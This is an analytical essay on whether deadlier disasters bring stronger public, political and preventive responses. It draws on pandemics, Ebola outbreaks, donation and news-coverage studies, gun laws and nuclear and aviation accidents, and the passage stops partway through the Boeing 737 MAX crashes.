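The 1918 influenza pandemic killed a far larger share of the people it infected than the 2009 pandemic did, and far more people in total, mostly young adults and small children. Many American cities closed schools and theatres, and San Francisco ordered people to wear masks. But these measures were short-lived, and when San Francisco brought back its mask order in January 1919, opponents founded an Anti-Mask League. Much of the world was at war when the worst wave struck, doctors had not identified the virus, and people were more used to losing relatives to infections. Some countries, including New Zealand in 1920, rewrote their health laws afterwards, but governments made no international agreement comparable to the one that followed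 SARS.

A mild pandemic may also make people less careful the next time. *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of Hong Kong population* suggests that experience with H1N1 may have led residents to underestimate H7N9, a much more lethal bird flu that infected people in China from 2013.

### Ebola in Africa and abroad

People resisted measures against Ebola despite its high fatality rate, so lethality alone does not ensure compliance. In August 2014, Liberia's government sealed off West Point, a poor district of the capital, Monrovia. Residents clashed with soldiers, and the government lifted the quarantine after ten days. Elsewhere in the region, angry crowds attacked health workers, accusing some of them of spreading the virus.

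The violence was far worse during the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, when attackers killed more than 25 health workers, according to Geo News' *Ebola patients flee in attacks on Congo health facilities, hobbling response* (2026). Militias carried out many of the attacks for political or financial gain. Other attackers were relatives who could not bury their dead, or people who thought the disease was a hoax. Both outbreaks were extremely lethal, so war and mistrust of the authorities in eastern Congo probably explain the difference in violence better than lethality does.

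Similar attacks have occurred in an outbreak that Congo declared in May 2026. By July, authorities had counted at least a dozen attacks on health facilities and workers, according to ABC News' *Safety fears limit Ebola response in Congo* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December, a fatality rate of 49.5%. The outbreak is the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, after the West African one, which infected more than 28,600 people, according to The Straits Times' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*.

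Many of the disputes are about burials. The bodies of Ebola victims are very infectious, so trained teams bury them. But local mourners customarily gather round the dead and may touch them. A resident quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Attacks on Ebola centres intensify in eastern DRC amid outbreak fears* said that when health workers refuse to hand over a body, people suspect them of trafficking organs.

High lethality could strengthen this mistrust. The Bundibugyo species of the virus has no approved treatment, so families often see relatives enter a treatment centre alive and die there. Those who already suspect the staff might blame them for the deaths. About two thirds of confirmed deaths have occurred outside treatment centres, according to a joint United Nations statement, *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), carried by allAfrica. Mistrust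 is one cause, but fighting also prevents many people from reaching care. According to the same statement, trained teams now handle almost 90% of registered burials, and the outbreak is under control in most of the places where it began.

Countries with almost no cases reacted strongly to Ebola in 2014. Doctors in the United States diagnosed Ebola in only four people, one of whom died. The governors of New York and New Jersey ordered 21-day quarantines for health workers who had treated patients in West Africa, and Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding. Australia and Canada stopped issuing most visas to people from the affected countries.

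The American government went further on 18 May 2026, when it used a public health law known as Title 42 to bar foreigners who had recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. An American doctor in Congo had just tested positive for Ebola, and the outbreak had 88 reported deaths, according to IBTimes UK's *Ebola Travel Ban Invoked for First Time Since COVID*. The government had never used this law against Ebola before. In July, officials told American citizens in Congo to spend 21 days elsewhere before coming home, according to CBS News' *U.S. citizens traveling in Congo must spend 21 days elsewhere*. The ban was still in force in October and covered even permanent residents of the United States, as Dada reported in *United States Extends Travel Ban To 3 African Countries* (2026).

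Bundibugyo is no more lethal than the strain that spread in West Africa, and far fewer people had died when the ban began, so neither lethality nor the death toll explains why the later response was harsher. The government had a precedent because it had used Title 42 during COVID-19. Barring travellers also carries little political risk, since most of the burden falls on people who cannot vote in the country that bars them. A very lethal disease may therefore lead other countries to restrict entry much more reliably than it leads people in the affected area to comply with health measures.

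The West African outbreak led governments to create or strengthen several institutions. WHO, which critics accused of declaring an emergency too late, set up a new emergencies programme. The African Union launched a public health agency, Africa CDC, and a group of governments and charities founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to pay for vaccines against neglected threats. But some of the preparation covered only the Zaire species of Ebola, which caused the West African outbreak. The two licensed Ebola vaccines are for that species. The first field tests used in 2026 also detected only Zaire, so they missed the new outbreak and health workers lost weeks.

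### What SARS and MERS left behind in East Asia

In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where it spread mainly inside hospitals. The government at first refused to name them, which angered the public. MERS infected 186 people and killed 38. Parliament then let officials trace patients through phone and bank card records and required them to publish information about patients' movements. Another reform let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first COVID-19 test kit on 4 February 2020, about two weeks after the country's first case.

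Public behaviour changed too. Surveys around Seoul found that fewer than a fifth of people wore masks during the MERS outbreak, and more than three quarters did during the COVID-19 outbreak in early 2020. Lethality can't explain the increase, because MERS killed a much larger share of those who caught it. Most Koreans had little chance of catching MERS if they stayed away from hospitals, whereas COVID-19 could spread almost anywhere.

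Hong Kong's habit of wearing masks seemed to fade after SARS. Lau and Yang's team found in 2003 and 2004 surveys that about 70% of people would wear masks in public if SARS came back. Between 2005 and 2008, the share who expected to wear a mask if H5N1 began to spread between people fell from 74% to 44%. Participants in *Qualitative study on the shifting sociocultural meanings of the facemask* said they had become hesitant to wear masks because of what other people now associated with masks.

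Yet almost everyone in Hong Kong wore a mask outdoors as soon as the city reported its first COVID-19 cases. Liao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Community psychological and behavioural responses to coronavirus disease 2019*, interviewed 30,827 residents during 2020 and found that mask-wearing never dropped. The lower figures from the years after SARS had poorly predicted what people would do in a real emergency. A society's experience of a lethal disease may have little visible effect for years and then make its response to the next one much faster.

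Trust in the government does not explain Hong Kong's response. Only 30 to 50% of residents were confident that the government could control COVID-19, and the share fell below 30% when infections rose. More confident residents kept their distance somewhat more, but people who distrusted officials could still buy and wear masks without cooperating with anyone. Trust probably matters more for measures like those in eastern Congo, where protecting a family from Ebola can mean handing over a sick relative, or a body, to strangers.

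Experience of SARS was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good response to COVID-19. New Zealand had no SARS deaths and kept COVID-19 deaths very low in 2020. Canada had 44 SARS deaths and created a national public health agency in response, but in 2020 it had many times more COVID-19 deaths per person than South Korea, Taiwan or Hong Kong. People who were cautious about infection didn't always get vaccinated. In early 2022, an Omicron wave killed about 9,000 people in Hong Kong, where many old people were still unvaccinated.

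### Separating lethality from everything else

Six outbreaks are too few to measure the effect of lethality, because transmissibility, the age of the victims, wealth, trust and past experience also differed. Comparing them can still rule out some simple explanations. The response cannot depend mainly on total deaths, or the 1918 influenza pandemic would have changed international law more than SARS did. Lethality alone cannot determine how strict governments are either, since they imposed much harsher restrictions against COVID-19 than against MERS, which is more lethal.

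Expected deaths explain the difference in government responses to pandemics better than either the share of people infected or the fatality rate alone. An unchecked COVID-19 epidemic that infected 60% of a country and killed 0.7% of those infected would kill about 4,200 people per million. The 2009 flu virus, if it infected 20% and killed 0.02% of them, would kill 40 per million. A government comparing these forecasts would have good reason to close schools for months for COVID-19 but not for the 2009 flu. MERS in South Korea was lethal but easy to confine to a few hospitals, so a national lockdown would have prevented very few deaths.

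The age of the victims seems to have mattered less than we might expect. The response to H1N1 was weak even though the disease endangered children and young adults. The reaction might still be stronger if the disease killed many more children.

Hong Kong is a better comparison because it faced several outbreaks with roughly the same wealth and culture. When COVID-19 arrived, about 90% of residents considered it severe or very severe, and more than 70% avoided crowded places. When H1N1 arrived, 21% thought it highly fatal and 55% avoided crowded places. Both surveys took place when the city had few cases, and everyone old enough to remember SARS could compare the new disease with it. The surveys asked about severity differently, and in early 2020 people could see Wuhan under lockdown. Still, this is some of the best evidence from past outbreaks that people take more precautions against a disease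 they believe to be deadlier. Behaviour differed much less than lethality did, however, and people were responding to how severe each disease seemed when it first appeared. Such early perceptions may be wrong.

### The Pandemic Agreement and money for preparedness

COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people as SARS, but the main treaty it inspired is not yet in force. In December 2021, WHO's members decided to negotiate a treaty, and the World Health Assembly adopted it as the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Governments cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products made from them, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

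Under the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Developing countries fear that they will hand over the data without a guarantee of vaccines. Developed countries want companies and researchers to be able to use the sequences anonymously, which would make it hard to hold them to any obligation, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and now aim to finish by May 2027, as WHO announced in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

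Countries argued over virus samples and access to vaccines before COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 influenza, objecting that companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members settled that dispute in 2011 with an agreement limited to influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. H5N1 had killed only a few hundred people by then, but more than half of confirmed patients had died, and governments feared it would start to spread easily between people.

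Governments also amended the International Health Regulations after COVID-19, with changes taking effect in September 2025, so the pandemic did not necessarily have less legal effect than SARS. The Pandemic Agreement, in which the United States is not taking part, is more ambitious than the 2005 revision because under it rich countries and drug companies would give up some control over scarce and valuable products. More deaths may make governments more eager to have an agreement without making them more willing to accept the concessions it requires.

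Funding for preparedness has followed a similar course. The Pandemic Fund, which WHO and the World Bank helped to create after COVID-19, gave out more than $1.2 billion in its first three rounds of grants, according to a WHO statement in allAfrica's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. In 2022 the two organisations had estimated that the world needed about an additional $10 billion a year in international funding. Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO* reported that COVID-19 raised spending on health emergencies only temporarily. Development assistance for health has since fallen to levels last seen in 2009.

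*Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Germany's draft budget for 2027 would further cut spending on global health and crisis preparedness while raising defence spending. WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018, after the West African Ebola outbreak, to check whether governments were preparing for the next emergency. In *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the board warns that a decade of investment has not kept up with the growing risk. The board's mandate ends this year, and it has asked governments to create a permanent body to track that risk.

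## Statistics on death tolls, news coverage, aid and new laws

Natural disasters are much more common than major outbreaks, and their death tolls range from zero to hundreds of thousands, so researchers can use them to study how the response changes with the number of deaths. In these studies, most of the people who sent money or aid lived far away and were in no danger, so the results are a better guide to sympathy, news coverage and politics than to fear or compliance.

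### Donations

Private donors give more after disasters that kill more people. *The number of fatalities drives disaster aid* (Evangelidis and Van den Bergh, 2013) found that donations depended on the number of deaths but not on the number of survivors affected, even though only survivors can use aid. The paper's model estimated that donors gave about $9,300 for each person killed in natural disasters between 2000 and 2010, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Disaster Relief Donations Track Number of People Killed, Not Survivors*.

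In the experiments that followed, participants read about disasters with different numbers of people killed and affected, then divided up relief money. They gave more when more people had died, even if few survivors needed help. But when they had to compare an earthquake that killed 4,500 people and affected 7,500 with one that killed 7,500 and affected 4,500, they favoured the one with more survivors in need. They still considered survivors when they judged a third disaster. Replacing the vague word "affected" with "homeless" also made participants give according to need. Donors may therefore rely on the death toll partly because it is the only number they understand.

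The figure of $9,300 depends heavily on a few enormous disasters. Smith, Ottoni-Wilhelm and Scharf reanalysed the same data in *The donation response to natural disasters*. The data covered 381 disasters, 124 of which attracted donations. They compared a model in which every death adds the same number of dollars with a logarithmic model, in which a given percentage rise in deaths produces a given percentage rise in donations. They then removed the disasters that had attracted the most money, one after another.

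| Disasters left out | Extra donations per death | Extra donations if deaths rise 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9,254 | 4.7% |
| 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami | $3,864 | 4.3% |
| Also the 2010 Haiti earthquake | $1,109 | 4.0% |
| Also the 2011 Japan tsunami | $714 | 3.5% |
| Also the 2010 Pakistan floods | $886 | 3.4% |

Leaving out four disasters cuts the dollar figure by about 90% but the percentage figure by less than a third. Smith and colleagues therefore prefer the logarithmic model, in which donations are proportional to deaths raised to the power 0.47. A disaster that kills ten times as many people would then attract about three times as much money. This is close to a square-root rule, as we would expect from psychophysical numbing. But donors' limited budgets could also produce the same curve, even if they cared equally about every death.

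Survivors also count for more in the logarithmic model. The number of people affected mattered about as much as the number killed in determining whether a disaster received any donations, though deaths still had more influence on the amount. Bad data may explain part of this difference, since agencies disagree much more about how many people a disaster affected than about how many it killed, and errors in measuring a factor usually make its effect look smaller than it is.

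Among the deadliest disasters, donations rose faster than deaths. When Smith and colleagues let the relationship between deaths and donations change at 5,778 deaths, a 10% rise in deaths went with 2.6% more money below that point and 15% more above it. This doesn't look like numbing, but only eight disasters were above that point. One was the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which struck the day after Christmas, when many people were at home watching television.

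The amount donated to a disaster appeal can be only loosely related to the number of deaths. The Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money for thirteen British charities, collected £107 million after the Haiti earthquake killed about 223,000 people, and £97 million after a 2013 typhoon killed about 7,400 in the Philippines. Its appeal for a 1991 cyclone that killed 139,000 people in Bangladesh raised £3.5 million, while its appeal for floods that killed 800 in Mozambique in 2000 raised £30 million. Across 33 of the committee's appeals, a 10% rise in deaths was associated with about 3% more money.

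Donations also fell quickly. Smith and colleagues used daily records from more than 100,000 British donors to follow six appeals. Gifts to the committee and its member charities rose to about eight times their usual level in the first week of an appeal and were back to normal after about two months. The increase began with the appeal, usually several days after the disaster, so people had seen the deaths on the news without giving much until someone asked them to.

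### News coverage and government relief

Deaths also affect government aid, partly through the news. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) studied about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States from 1968 to 2002. American television networks covered roughly a tenth of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about a fifth. The chance of coverage and the chance of relief were each about ten percentage points higher for disasters with ten times as many deaths. For disasters that affected ten times as many people, the chance of relief was also about ten points higher, but the chance of coverage was only three points higher.

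Severe disasters are likely to get both news coverage and relief, so it is hard to show that coverage causes relief. To test whether it does, Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympic Games and other big stories, such as the O.J. Simpson trial, which left less time for disasters on the evening news but did not change how much help people needed.

Disasters during the Olympics were about five percentage points less likely to appear on the news and six points less likely to receive relief. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster on the busiest news days had to kill about six times as many as one on the quietest.

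News coverage made the most difference to whether moderately severe disasters received relief. For those covered only when there was little other news, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points. Regardless of coverage, the 2004 tsunami would have received American aid and many small floods would have received none. The study measured only whether the office sent relief, not how much. The American ambassador could release the first payment by declaring a disaster, and until 2002 that payment could not exceed $25,000.

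The type of disaster affected the chance of news coverage far more than the Olympics did. The last column of the table gives the number of deaths each type would need to be as likely to get coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person, if the country, season and number of people affected were the same.

| Type of disaster | Share on network news | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
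| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

These ratios are much less precise than they look. Coverage rises so slowly with deaths that a small error in the estimated chance of coverage causes a very large error in the number of deaths needed for equal coverage. I calculate from the paper's estimates that an error of ten percentage points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty, would change a ratio roughly fivefold. Even then, a food shortage would need thousands of times as many deaths as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of coverage.

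A disaster in Africa had to kill 45 times as many people as a similar one in Europe to have the same chance of news coverage, and a disaster in the Pacific had to kill 91 times as many.

Most of the epidemics in the data were outbreaks in poor countries that posed little threat to American viewers, and they killed about 250 people each on average. The low figure for epidemics therefore doesn't mean that Americans would ignore a deadly pandemic, and COVID-19 dominated the news from early 2020. Still, the comparison suggests that a disease steadily killing people in distant places could cause a great many deaths before it got as much attention as one earthquake.

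### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. Thomas Birkland, who did much to develop the idea, argued that such events are also fairly rare and that their harm is concentrated in a particular place or group of people. An earthquake fits this description well, but a food shortage that kills the same number of people over a year does not, because people don't all learn of it on the same day.

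Birkland argues that a focusing event does not produce new laws by itself, but gives people who already wanted a change a chance to push for it, perhaps by opening a policy window. On this view, the death toll helps determine how much attention a disaster gets, but that attention can fade before anything happens if nobody has organised around the problem or if powerful groups disagree about the solution. Birkland contrasted earthquakes in the United States, where engineers and scientists had long campaigned for better preparation, with hurricanes, which had no comparable group of advocates.

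### Disasters and preventive policy in 85 countries

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* and found no sign that deaths led governments to prepare better. Countries that had just suffered unusually deadly disasters did not improve their policies more than others did.

The researchers measured policy using governments' reports to the United Nations under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 plan for reducing disaster risk. Each government scored itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as passing laws, setting up early warning systems and preparing for emergencies. They calculated how much each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015.

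They then compared this change with the disasters each country had suffered in 2007–2011. Because the usual number of disaster deaths varies widely between countries, they divided each country's recent deaths by its own long-run average. A score of 2 meant that disasters had been twice as deadly as usual. They calculated the averages from a database of 10,976 disasters between 1970 and 2011, and used most of those disasters only for this purpose.

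About three quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those with unusually deadly disasters improved no more than the others, and perhaps slightly less. The result was much the same when the researchers counted economic losses, people affected or the number of disasters instead of deaths, and when they calculated the long-run average over 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. Differences in income, starting scores and types of disaster did not explain the result.

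Deaths predicted little about how much a country's score changed. For example, Japan and Chile both had major earthquakes and losses far above their usual level, but Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the study, while Japan's did not change. The largest increase, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

### How far to trust the result

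The scores are the weakest part of the study. Officials graded their own governments, and different officials may have done so in different years. Togo's average fell by 1.21 points on a five-point scale in about four years, which could reflect a real collapse in policy or a stricter official. The researchers compared the scores with published accounts in only two countries, Swaziland and Chile. Random errors in the scores would make a weak link between deaths and policy hard to detect.

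Disasters could also change how officials grade themselves. A government that gives itself a 4 for its warning system may lower the score after a flood shows that the system doesn't work. If it then repairs the system, its score might only return to 4, and the study would show no progress. This might explain why countries with worse disasters appeared to improve slightly less.

Timing is also a problem because the starting scores come from the same years as the disasters. If a country suffered an earthquake in 2008 and passed new laws in 2009, those laws could already be part of its starting score. The study would also miss reforms that took longer than a few years. It could not include the tsunami warning system that countries around the Indian Ocean built after 2004, because that work began before the first reports.

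Comparing deaths with a country's own average can also make a small death toll look extreme. By the researchers' count, Australia had 21 deaths and a score of 2.94, which makes it one of the countries with the most unusual losses, yet few people would expect 21 deaths to transform national policy. If governments respond only above some absolute number of deaths, a sample with many small disasters could hide that response.

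The study also covered only policies for reducing disaster risk. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, Nohrstedt points out that Japan changed its energy policy after the 2011 tsunami caused the nuclear accident at Fukushima. Japan's score of zero therefore does not reflect what was probably its most important response.

These problems make it unsafe to conclude that deaths have no effect on prevention. But a large, general effect should have appeared in at least some versions of the test. Nohrstedt and colleagues calculated trends for each type of severity, each area of policy and each long-run average, and only six were statistically significant. This is good evidence that deadlier disasters don't reliably lead governments to prepare for the next one, but weaker evidence about the rare disasters that kill tens of thousands.

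### Mass shootings and gun laws

Deaths had a clearer effect on lawmaking after mass shootings in the United States. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 gun bills dating from 1990 to 2014 from all fifty states. They compared states that had just had a mass shooting with states that had not, counting only shootings that killed at least four people and were not connected with gangs, other crimes or family disputes.

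A mass shooting led legislators in the state where it happened to introduce 15% more gun bills over the following year, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death increased the number of bills by 2.3%. At that rate, a shooting that killed fourteen people would lead to about a quarter more bills than one that killed four.

The way people died mattered more than how many died. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of American gun deaths in this period. Luca and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that about 125 deaths in separate gun homicides would lead to as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. This fits the idea of a focusing event, since separate murders rarely attract much attention beyond the places where they happen. But the victims also differ, and legislators may respond more strongly to the deaths of schoolchildren than to those of young men in poor neighbourhoods.

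News coverage is a plausible reason that deadlier shootings are followed by more bills. Shootings that killed ten or more people received much more time on the evening news than less deadly ones, and each extra hour of coverage was associated with 13% more bills. Because coverage increased with the death toll, the researchers could not separate the two effects.

The bills that became law often did the opposite of what gun-control campaigners wanted. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions more than doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The number did not change significantly in states that Democrats controlled, and laws tightening restrictions did not increase significantly overall. Some Republican legislators responded to the shootings by arguing that armed teachers could stop an attacker.

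Very deadly shootings may have a different effect. After shootings that killed at least ten people, legislatures under both parties passed more laws tightening gun restrictions. This could be a threshold response, but the evidence is only eleven cases, each a single state in a single year. The classification of laws was also incomplete. Readers who judged whether each law tightened or loosened restrictions disagreed on 48% of the laws, and the analysis excluded those.

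The study probably underestimates the total response because it compares states with each other. If a shooting in Connecticut led legislators in every state to introduce more bills, the comparison would miss that increase. It also measures only what happened within about a year, so it can't show whether the laws lasted or saved lives.

### Wartime deaths and COVID-19

One study suggests that a very large death toll can affect a society for generations. *Scarred but Wiser* (Lokshin, Kolchin and Ravallion, 2020) compared deaths in the Second World War with deaths from COVID-19 in 48 countries, mostly in Europe and Central Asia. Countries that had lost a larger share of their population in the war had fewer COVID-19 deaths per person by the end of August 2020. For an average country, 10% more wartime deaths were associated with about 4% fewer COVID-19 deaths.

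Their explanation starts with a country deciding how much to invest in protection, which they call τ. Protection includes hospitals and welfare programmes, but also the trust and cooperation that make people willing to follow rules. The country chooses τ to make this as large as possible:

p × E[u(τ, 1)] + (1 − p) × u(τ, 0)

Here p is the chance of another disaster, u is the country's welfare, and 1 and 0 stand for a period with a disaster and one without. E means that people have to estimate how well they would do in a disaster. Protection helps if a disaster comes but wastes money otherwise. People who have never lived through a disaster underestimate how much protection would help, so they choose less of it. The model also predicts that a country that gets through the next disaster easily will become complacent.

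The results seem to fit both predictions. In the second wave, from August to December 2020, wartime deaths were no longer significantly linked to COVID-19 deaths. Death rates rose in countries that had suffered more in the war and fell in those that had suffered less.

But the virus may have reached some countries later. Many of the countries with the heaviest wartime losses are in eastern Europe, which mostly escaped the first wave but had many deaths in the autumn. If they had few deaths in the spring because fewer infected travellers had arrived, the same pattern would appear even if people had learned nothing from the war. Lokshin and colleagues still found the link after adjusting for several other differences, including income, age and membership of the communist bloc. They found no significant link between wartime deaths and deaths from heart disease or seasonal influenza, which makes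 it less likely that these countries are just healthier or worse at recording deaths. None of these checks accounts for when the virus arrived.

The sample is also smaller than it appears, because the researchers based their estimates for countries that did not exist during the war, such as the former Yugoslav republics, on the losses of the larger state. And they did not measure whether countries that suffered more in the war had invested more in protection. Hong Kong's rapid adoption of masks during COVID-19, after SARS, is more convincing evidence of a lasting lesson, since both events were epidemics and many of the same people lived through them.

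### Voters reward relief

Governments may neglect prevention because voters don't reward it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending in 3,141 American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party won more votes in counties that had received disaster relief. On average, spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters, had no effect on the party's vote.

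Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single presidential term and about $15 in total. Even so, a president who cared only about the next election would do better to spend on relief after a disaster than on preparedness before it.

Voters may have several reasons for this. Relief often arrives as a payment to a particular family or farmer, while everyone nearby shares the benefit of a flood wall. People can see what relief has done for them but not the damage that a flood wall prevented. The wall may also not be needed until after the president who paid for it has left office, so a different president gets the credit.

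Voters may support preparedness but not know about the spending, or doubt that the government is using it well. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes research in which Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found more public interest in preparedness than legislators usually assume. If they are right, politicians could win votes by preparing for disasters but mistakenly believe they can't. But voters have to weigh preparedness against everything else they want from a president.

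### Caution fades

People's own precautions also weaken as they forget a disaster. The economist Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9% in the year after a flood. It then declined steadily and was back to its earlier level after about nine years. Residents dropped their insurance even though one flood doesn't usually make the next much less likely.

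Gallagher found an increase about a third as large in communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market as one that had. People there had probably learned about the flood from the news. One explanation for the decline is that people forgot about the flood. Another is that people who moved to the area afterward never knew about it.

Responses fade at different rates. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, most disasters that reached the network news appeared on only one day. British donations lasted about two months, and flood insurance about nine years. A flood wall or vaccine stockpile may not be needed for decades, so someone has to keep paying for it long after the public has stopped thinking about the disaster that led to it.

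This may be why more deaths lead to attention and relief much more reliably than to lasting prevention. An ambassador can approve relief within days, while the public is still watching, and can end it when the emergency is over. A legislature may not meet for months, and its members have to agree on what went wrong and who should pay to prevent a repeat. More deaths make the problem harder to ignore, but legislators may still disagree about its cause and who should pay.

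## Technological accidents with few deaths and with many

Governments sometimes agree quickly on a cause and a remedy after an accident that killed few people or nobody, while little changes after some accidents that killed thousands. The table compares several well-known accidents and one scientific discovery.

| Event | Deaths before the response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 100 | An American law requiring evidence of safety before a drug goes on sale |
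| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Far-reaching changes in American nuclear regulation |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | None counted | A binding treaty in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 | Two binding conventions within five months |
| *Doña Paz* ferry, 1987 | About 4,400 | Little lasting improvement in ferry safety |
| Fukushima, 2011 | None from radiation | A non-binding international plan, and Germany's exit from nuclear power |
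| Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 | 189 | A notice to pilots |
| Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | 157 more | A worldwide grounding within days |

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. A pressure valve had stuck open, but the control room instruments showed it as closed. The operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing cooling water, and they reduced the emergency supply, so the core overheated.

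Very little radiation escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose among the 2 million people in the area at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. Investigators detected no effects on anyone's health.

Far more people evacuated than officials had advised. Pennsylvania's governor advised only pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, a few thousand people in all. About 140,000 people left, according to The Option Space, a blog that has compared historical disasters to see which led to international agreements. Officials had contradicted each other about the danger, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a fictional nuclear accident and its cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident.

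The preventive response was also large. In its *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, the NRC says that no other event has affected nuclear regulation as much. The agency stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, expanding a programme that had begun in 1977. It also required better operator training and clearer controls, and plants began to rehearse their emergency plans several times a year. The industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which put pressure on badly run plants by comparing them with the others.

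John Ahearne, an NRC commissioner at the time, thought the Three Mile Island accident mainly affected the relationship between the regulator and the industry. *Regulatory Impact of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 Accident* (Ahearne, 1989) says that technical professionals on both sides had been comfortable solving problems together before the accident, and that this changed afterward.

Utilities in the United States had been cancelling nuclear reactors since the mid-1970s, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs were rising. The accident at Three Mile Island probably made this existing decline worse. People also often blame the accident for the decline itself, since the NRC approved no new reactors until 2012.

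The Three Mile Island accident also gave existing critics a larger audience. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protesters who had opposed plants such as Diablo Canyon and Seabrook, and who had taught themselves enough engineering and law to find each plant's faults. The magazine dates the political reaction against that culture to the Republican Congress of the 1990s. Even so, the inspectors, the drills and INPO have lasted more than forty years, far longer than most responses to natural disasters.

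### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

Some risk analysts have proposed measuring the social cost of an accident as Nᵏ, where N is the number of deaths and k is a constant. If k is 1, every death counts equally. Many people think k should be above 1, because one accident that kills 100 people seems worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. If k is 1.5, the single large accident counts as ten times as bad as the 100 small ones combined.

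Slovic and colleagues argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no formula based only on N is good enough, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. At Three Mile Island, an extreme example, N was zero, so the formula gives a social cost of zero for any positive k.

Slovic tried to explain why some accidents have much more signal value than others. In the surveys behind *Perception of risk* (1987), people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on many scales. Two qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences in their ratings. People dread a hazard if they feel unable to control it and think it could kill many people at once. They find it unfamiliar if it is new, or if its harm is invisible or takes years to appear. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government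 to regulate it. Experts' ratings of risk followed the number of deaths per year much more closely than the public's did.

On this account, a partial meltdown that trained operators fail to recognise for hours has high signal value because the same thing might happen at dozens of other reactors.

This explanation is circular if we judge an accident's signal value by how strongly people reacted to it. Slovic's surveys partly avoid this problem. In ratings he and his colleagues published in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, people already regarded nuclear power as exceptionally dreadful and unfamiliar. But ratings of a whole technology can't predict which of its accidents will cause alarm.

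Public dread also only partly explains the new rules. Engineers and officials wrote most of them, and many had learned that a series of small faults and mistakes could melt a reactor core, which they had thought very unlikely.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes make it easier to separate the effect of the death toll from the effect of evidence. They involved the same fault and happened less than five months apart, and the second crash killed fewer people.

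On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the plane's nose was too high, so MCAS, software that Boeing had not told pilots about, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

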